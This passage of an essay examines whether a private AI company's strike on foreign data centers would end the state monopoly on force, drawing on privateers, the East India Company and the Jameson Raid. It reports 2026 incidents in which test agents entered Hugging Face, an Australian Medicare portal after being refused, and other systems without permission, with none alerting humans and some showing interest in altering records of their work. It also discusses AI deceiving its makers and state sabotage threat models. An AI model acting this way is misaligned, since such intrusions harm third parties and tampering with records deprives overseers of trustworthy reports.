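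The company's supporters saw the government's response as itself an abuse. Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* describes the designation as previously used only against foreign companies such as Huawei, and calls its use in contract negotiations with an American company unprecedented. The two courts disagreed on whether the government was punishing Anthropic for its opinions. The podcast host Robert Wiblin, answering Anthropic's critics, argued that people can reasonably consider a decision's consequences as well as who has the right to make it.

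A reader who replied to *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* objected more broadly that governments that avoid accountability also use violence capriciously, by letting officials make exceptions to the published rules. Yudkowsky had defended state force only in states that work well, but his treaty would need the cooperation of some that do not.

A state could also attack the AI industry for its own advantage. Thompson warned that if AI became as powerful as nuclear weapons and China could not buy advanced chips, China would have an incentive to destroy TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of them, so that nobody had AI. Such an attack would stop rival projects much as a private AI strike would, but it would not break the state monopoly on external violence because a state would carry it out.

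States have also used their monopoly brutally. Even after the abolition of privateering, navies sank merchant ships without warning in the twentieth century. But it still matters who holds the power. A government attacked by another state knows whom to hold responsible, and in some countries courts and voters can restrain officials, as the California judge did. Company leaders who ordered a strike without authority would have bypassed all of these checks. The checks are weak in dictatorships and between nuclear powers, so leaving force to states makes clear who is responsible for it but does not ensure that they will use it wisely.

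### Privateers, the East India Company and the Jameson Raid

A private AI strike resembles several older kinds of private force on Thomson's three questions but matches none of them. The table adds a column for the state's permission.

| Actor | Who owns the means? | Who decides on force? | Authority or market? | What had a state permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American privateer, 1812 | Investors | Congress chooses the enemy; the captain chooses ships | Mostly market | Captures from one enemy in one war |
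| English East India Company, before 1773 | Shareholders | The company | Mixed | War with non-Christian rulers, under its charter |
| Jameson's column, 1895 | The South Africa Company | Rhodes and Jameson | Company orders | A police force, but no invasion |
| Private AI strike | The AI company | Its leaders, and perhaps the AI system | Company orders | Nothing |

Privateers are the weakest comparison for a private AI strike, because an AI company acting alone would have no commission, bond or prize court to restrain it. A prize court could also order a captor to return a ship, but nobody could return chips that an AI had melted.

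A private AI strike would resemble privateering more closely in motive. A company that disabled its rivals would gain their customers even if its leaders wanted to prevent a catastrophe, and outsiders would have no good way to tell which motive drove it. Both of the old moral objections to mercenaries, that they fought outside legitimate control and for private gain, would therefore apply.

If a government commissioned the strike, the company would become something like a privateer. The 2026 memorandum could not serve as the commission, because officials are not allowed to approve operations that amount to a use of force under international law.

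The East India Company is a better comparison for scale and independence, since its army was larger than Britain's and it chose its own wars. But it held those powers under charters from the Crown, and Parliament could later demand more control whenever the company needed a renewal or a loan. An AI company has no such charter, so the government's leverage comes from what the company buys and sells. Thompson noted that Anthropic depended on cloud computing from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all of which have defense contracts, so a ban on doing business with it could have ruined it. Parliament took over the East India Company's army 85 years after imposing its first controls. An AI strike would probably have to be sudden, or rivals would have time to protect themselves, so a government would need its controls in place beforehand.

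In its later years, the East India Company was closer to the kind of supplier the Pentagon wants. By 1838 ministers could send the company's army to war, though shareholders still nominally owned the company. The Pentagon similarly wants private firms to own the AI and the government to decide on any lawful use of it. Anthropic accepted most of that arrangement but kept a veto over two uses.

The Jameson Raid is the closest precedent for a private AI strike. A company had armed men for a purpose its government had approved, and its agents used them in peacetime to attack a foreign state without authorization. Jameson relied on a prearranged appeal for help and expected his arrival to settle the matter. Company leaders planning a strike would similarly rely on an emergency they had judged for themselves and on success to justify them.

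Jameson, however, needed about 600 men to ride with him, and any of them could have refused. A strike might need only a few people to instruct an AI system, which might then choose the targets and methods. In asking who decides on force, Thomson assumed that the answer would be a person or an institution. Critch warned that an AI carrying out such an attack could be deceiving its makers or pursuing aims they did not understand. If the AI went beyond its instructions, the company would own the weapon, but some of the damage would not result from any person's decision.

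## What would decide whether a private AI strike reversed the state monopoly

A private AI strike would break the rule that only states may authorize force abroad, and the rule would end if governments then stopped enforcing it. People have broken it before without ending it. After the arrest of Simon Mann and his men in 2004, for example, no government treated their plot as a sign that private invasions had become acceptable.

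### When a breach becomes a reversal

A strike could lead to a reversal of the state monopoly if states were unable to punish the company, chose not to, or began to license other companies to do the same.

If governments licensed AI companies to attack foreign data centers, they would undo the abolition of privateering but still decide who could use force, as Congress did in 1812. If a company attacked on its own authority and nobody punished it, that control would have passed into private hands, which would do more damage to the state's authority.

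Whether a private AI strike reversed the state monopoly would depend more on what the leaders of a second AI company concluded from the treatment of the first than on any single lenient decision. Britain never prosecuted Rhodes for the Jameson Raid, yet its control over private force was stronger afterward because it had taken command of his company's armed men. The monopoly would survive if the second company's leaders expected a strike to end in prison and the loss of their company. If they expected to keep their freedom and their systems as long as the attack worked, it would be gone, even if every government still endorsed it in speeches.

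### A strike from state A on states B and C

Suppose an AI company in state A believes that two foreign projects are about to build an AI that nobody could control. One project is in state B, a nuclear power and A's main rival, and the other is in state C, a small ally of A. Overnight, the company uses its own AI systems to disable the data centers both projects depend on. In the morning, its chief executive announces that the company acted alone, prevented a catastrophe and has no further demands.

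B and C would have to decide whether to believe him. The announcement identifies the company, but B could not easily rule out that A's intelligence services had helped. A would have to say quickly what it had known. Chamberlain disowned the Jameson Raid while it was still under way. If A waited a week to see whether the strike had worked, it would look like an accomplice.

B and C would then make demands, probably that A prosecute the company's leaders, shut down the system and pay for the damage. B could also threaten to destroy the company's data centers, which are on A's territory.

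A's hardest decision would be what to do with the company, which might now own the most advanced AI in the world. If A shut the system down, it would give up a great advantage over B. If A left it running, B would conclude that A approved. If A took over the system and used it, B would face a rival state with the same advantage.

The four explanations of how states gave up private force imply different reactions to a private AI strike. The table applies each one to this case, which none of them originally covered.

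| Explanation | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted wars | Disowns and punishes the company, then tightens its laws | Rejects any denial and demands that A control its companies | Makes the same demand through diplomacy |
| Great-power rivalry | Protects the company if A gains more than it risks; seeks a ban if its own data centers are the most exposed | Retaliates, or licenses hackers as a cheap weapon | Joins any ban that protects its own industry |
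| Trade, cost and technology | Hires the company or takes it over if its own forces cannot do as much | Builds the same ability or hires firms that have it | Buys protection, perhaps from a company in A |
| Norms and citizenship | Prosecutes the leaders, unless the public thinks they saved lives | Condemns force outside legitimate control | Condemns it too |

Britain's response to the Jameson Raid best fits the explanation that states curbed private force to avoid unwanted wars. Ministers disowned the raid and put its leader on trial while Germany was threatening to get involved. Cost explains why the company kept its charter. The explanation based on norms fits worst, because London society treated Jameson as a hero.

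However, the raid failed, so it is a weak guide to how a state would treat a successful strike. It had won Britain nothing worth keeping by the time ministers had to choose a punishment. When the English East India Company's attack on Hormuz succeeded, James I took a share of the prizes instead of punishing the company. A would face the same temptation after a successful strike.

### Whether a company could act without its home state

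Several recent writers think that companies now have abilities that states lack. Kris (2026) argues in *Non-State Entities and National Security* that technology, data and talent have moved from governments to private firms, which often discover cyberattacks before governments do. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that the leading AI companies understand their systems better than regulators do, so a sudden advance could take governments by surprise. He does not regard an AI that surpasses humans in every field as certain, but writes that if those companies built one, they could launch cyberattacks or make new weapons to seize power.

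The answer also depends on which country A is. Segal has little doubt that the Communist Party commands China's technology firms. A Chinese company would therefore find it much harder than an American one to prepare a strike without its government's knowledge.

In 2026 several American companies discovered that AI agents they were testing, which are systems that carry out tasks with little human direction, had entered other organizations' computers without permission. These intrusions were not deliberate strikes, because nobody had told the agents to attack those organizations.

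In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) reports that Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 and that OpenAI did not identify its own models as the source until days later. Anthropic then reviewed its records and found that its models had entered the systems of three organizations, two of which had not noticed. Meta and Google later disclosed similar incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who’s legally responsible?* (2026).

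These incidents suggest that a company's systems can act abroad without its home government's knowledge, since for a time even the companies did not know. They also offer evidence about whether anyone involved would object. Jameson's men could have refused to ride or warned the authorities. ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident* reports that none of the about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's test alerted a human. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, found that at least a fifth of the agents showed interest in altering the records of their own work.

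A strike would be harder to hide than these intrusions, at least once it began, because operators notice when a data center stops working. Preparing it would also involve people and suppliers who might talk. Even if a company could attack without A's help, it would probably need A's protection afterward, because it has no army or air force to defend its data centers from B. Unless its AI could defend them, its safety would depend on B's reluctance to attack A.

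### The Medicare portal case

Australia provides the clearest example of a foreign government dealing with an intrusion by an AI company's agent. In June 2026 OpenAI was testing an agent that lacked some of the safeguards of its public models, and assigned it to research public spending on medicine. The agent entered a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, after the portal had refused it some information, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, calling the impact "relatively minor".

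The government learned of it slowly. Most of the dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and messages that a minister released on November 23.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent enters the portal |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the incident during a review of past tests |
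| September 10 | OpenAI emails an address where the public can report security flaws |
| September 11 | Staff at the agency that runs Medicare read the email |
| September 15 | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office learns of the incident |
| September 24 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public |

OpenAI took 54 days to notice what its agent had done and another 29 to tell the Australians, who took nine more to inform their prime minister. At that pace, B's government would have demanded answers three months after the strike. Because of the delay, Australia also depended on the company for the basic facts.

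On September 29 OpenAI apologized in a blog post and acknowledged that it should have notified the government sooner (Smalley and Greig, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, 2026). A week later its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized again before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney, after Sam Altman, the chief executive, declined to appear (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026).

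Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had waited to understand more of the facts, but now thought it better to notify people with partial information. He agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, the company confirmed that its agents had recently accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, though some of that data was public. It had notified more than 100 organizations worldwide of incidents in which its agents did things nobody intended.

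On November 10 the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered. *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a new regulator will be able to impose large fines, and that companies will have to report serious incidents quickly and let outside experts test their systems. The government plans to introduce the law in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic had both told parliament that they would welcome a duty to report, and they acknowledged that reporting was then at their own discretion, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

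The review also suggested a new crime of "failure to prevent", which a company would commit if an AI model it had developed did harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. The Geneva arbitrators applied a similar standard to the British government in the *Alabama* case.

Nobody in Australia has prosecuted OpenAI. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the federal police said in November they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation. Albanese did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether the company had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law. The lack of a prosecution is weak evidence that the state chose not to punish, because the harm was small and unintended and the government responded by drafting new penalties, much as Parliament strengthened the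 Foreign Enlistment Act after the *Alabama* escaped.

### Whom the victims would blame

The Australian government treated the incident as OpenAI's failure and did not make it a dispute with the United States. Albanese complained to Altman, and the new rules apply to companies. One would expect this of C, a friendly state with good reasons to avoid a quarrel. Australia also wants American AI companies to invest and train their models there, partly because ministers think this would give them more influence over the companies.

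Chinese officials used harsher language but also focused on the technology. In September the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, published an article about OpenAI agents that had taken over a German programmers' website and posted more than 10,000 messages there. Global Times' *Chinese security authorities warn of evolving risks as AI agents hijack website* (2026) reports the ministry's warning that safeguards were falling behind what agents could do. The minister, Chen Yixin, named one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model as risks to Chinese infrastructure, but *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) notes that he did not accuse anyone of using them against China.

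A rival government that believes it is the victim may be quicker to blame the other state. The same month, three American security agencies accused four Chinese AI companies of distillation, which means copying the abilities of American models by collecting their answers in bulk. According to AP's *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, the agencies said the companies did this "likely with Chinese government awareness". China called the accusations unfounded. Distillation is not force, but this case is closer to B's position than Australia's is, because the two countries are rivals and the alleged copying helped China.

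B would have stronger grounds for suspicion. A strike would benefit A, and if A were the United States, it would already have a program for directing private hacking under the August 2026 memorandum. B might think the company had acted on secret orders. B might also accept a denial it did not believe, as the American government did in Syria in 2018, if it feared war with A more than it wanted to punish anyone.

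The 2026 incidents make it harder for a government to plead ignorance. The *Alabama* rules on what a government had to prevent concerned ships in wartime, but the same reasoning applies to AI agents. A government whose companies have repeatedly disclosed that their agents entered foreign computers cannot easily claim that it had no reason to watch them. If it also requires companies to report such incidents, it will have more information, and that claim will be even harder to make.

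### States as the saboteurs

The scenario so far assumes that B does not expect A to attack its data centers. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that governments should expect such attacks from one another. In their view, any state about to build an AI far more capable than humans endangers the others, because it could use the AI to dominate them or lose control of it. The others would therefore sabotage the project, by covertly disrupting its work or by bombing its data centers.

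They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers don't attack each other because each could destroy the other in return. They think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers. To keep it stable, they recommend that governments make clear in advance how they would escalate, place data centers far from cities, and let rivals see what the data centers are doing. As a precedent, they cite American discussions in the early 1960s about crippling China's nuclear program.

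Sabotage by states, even if dangerous, would leave the state monopoly intact, but it would make a private AI strike harder to contain. If B already expected A to sabotage its projects, B would probably treat the company's announcement as a cover story. A might even use a company as cover, as James I's advisers had proposed to do in Virginia. The strike would also leave A's company ahead of everyone else, which would give B the reason for sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe.

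*Superintelligence Strategy* also depends on governments knowing what their rivals are building. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a survey of strategies and open research questions, raises the objection that such a standoff is stable only while states can see and reach each other's projects. Security would have to be strong enough to keep private groups from getting the AI but weak enough to let foreign governments observe and sabotage it. These conditions may hold while the most advanced systems need many thousands of chips, but that could change. If private strikes are possible, the standoff also requires that a state can tell its rival's attack from a company's.

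### Punishing, seizing or adopting

A legal case against the leaders of a deliberate strike would be easier than one over the 2026 incidents. Most of the main American law on computer intrusion requires intent, which the chief executive would have announced in a deliberate strike. According to lawyers writing in Mondaq, one provision covers recklessness and might apply to a company that disabled safeguards while its system could still reach outside networks. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) found that existing law may give no clear answer to those questions.

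The federal government's willingness to act is less certain. As of September 24, the FBI had not announced any investigation into the agents' attacks. Its director, Kash Patel, told Congress that the bureau should pursue people who create such models to commit a crime, which would include the leaders of a strike. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI and called its leaders' decisions "reckless" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). President Trump preferred to let the companies police themselves.

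American states went further. Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* reports that Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI's work on its most advanced models unless outsiders oversaw it. In November, California sued the company over the Hugging Face attack. YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026) summarizes the state's claim that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing and missed warnings. According to Sài Gòn Giải Phóng's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese summary of NBC News coverage, the state alleges that OpenAI made only 27 of these incidents public.

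California's suit matters for the scenario because "state A" is not a single decision maker. A president who welcomed the result of a strike could pardon its leaders for federal crimes, as Trump pardoned the Blackwater guards. He could not pardon crimes under California law, and a pardon would not end a civil suit. In a country without independent courts or regional governments, the ruler's approval might be enough to protect them from both prosecution and lawsuits.

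The table lists A's main choices. Only the last would reverse the monopoly by itself, but some of the others would make reversal more likely.

| What A does | Who controls the AI afterward? | Does A answer to B and C? | Effect on the state monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecutes the leaders and pays for the damage | The company, under supervision, or A | Yes | It survives |
| Seizes the system and keeps the advantage | A | Only if it pays | States keep authority, but responsibility weakens |
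| Adopts the strike as its own | The company or A | Yes, as the attacker | It survives in form, but other companies may expect the same approval |
| Disowns the strike and does nothing | The company | No | It ends if others copy the company and also go unpunished |
| Tries to stop the company and fails | The company | It cannot control what happens next | It ends, at least in A |

Under international law, a state can become responsible for a private attack by adopting it afterward. After Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the International Court of Justice held that Iran's leaders had turned the occupation into an act of the Iranian state by approving it and deciding to continue it. So if A praised the strike and kept the resulting advantage, B could hold A responsible as the attacker, whatever A had known beforehand.

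If a state adopted a company's unauthorized attack as its own, it would endanger the state monopoly on force more than it appears to in law. The company would have chosen the target, the timing and the risk of war, and other companies would learn that they could attack first and seek permission later. Seizing the company would encourage them much less, because its leaders would lose what they fought for. Russia recently took over Wagner in this way, though it was responding to a mutiny that threatened the Russian government itself.

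### If no state could punish the company

In the 2026 incidents, governments could still summon, sue and regulate the companies. They might be unable to do so with a company that could disable every rival data center. B could attack the company only by attacking A. C might depend on it for cloud computing, communications and protection from other hackers. Hammond-Errey (2026) argues in *Architectures of AI* that technology companies can already pressure or reward smaller states that are deciding whether to use force, because those states rely on a few foreign firms for their data, computing and networks. C might therefore protest but keep using the company's services.

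A would have more options, because the company's staff, buildings and electricity supply are in its territory. But A would have to act before the company could stop it. If the company's AI could disable foreign data centers at will, it could presumably also disable A's police and military networks. A also could not count on the kind of leverage that Parliament had over the East India Company, unless the AI company still needed something from A.

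Some of the measures Kris proposes for military suppliers would reduce this danger. Governments could buy from several companies instead of one, review mergers that concentrate important abilities, or regulate essential firms as public utilities. He also warns that governments can abuse their power over companies, and he recommends more transparency and legal protection against coercion. A government adopting such measures cannot yet know which company, if any, could carry out a strike.
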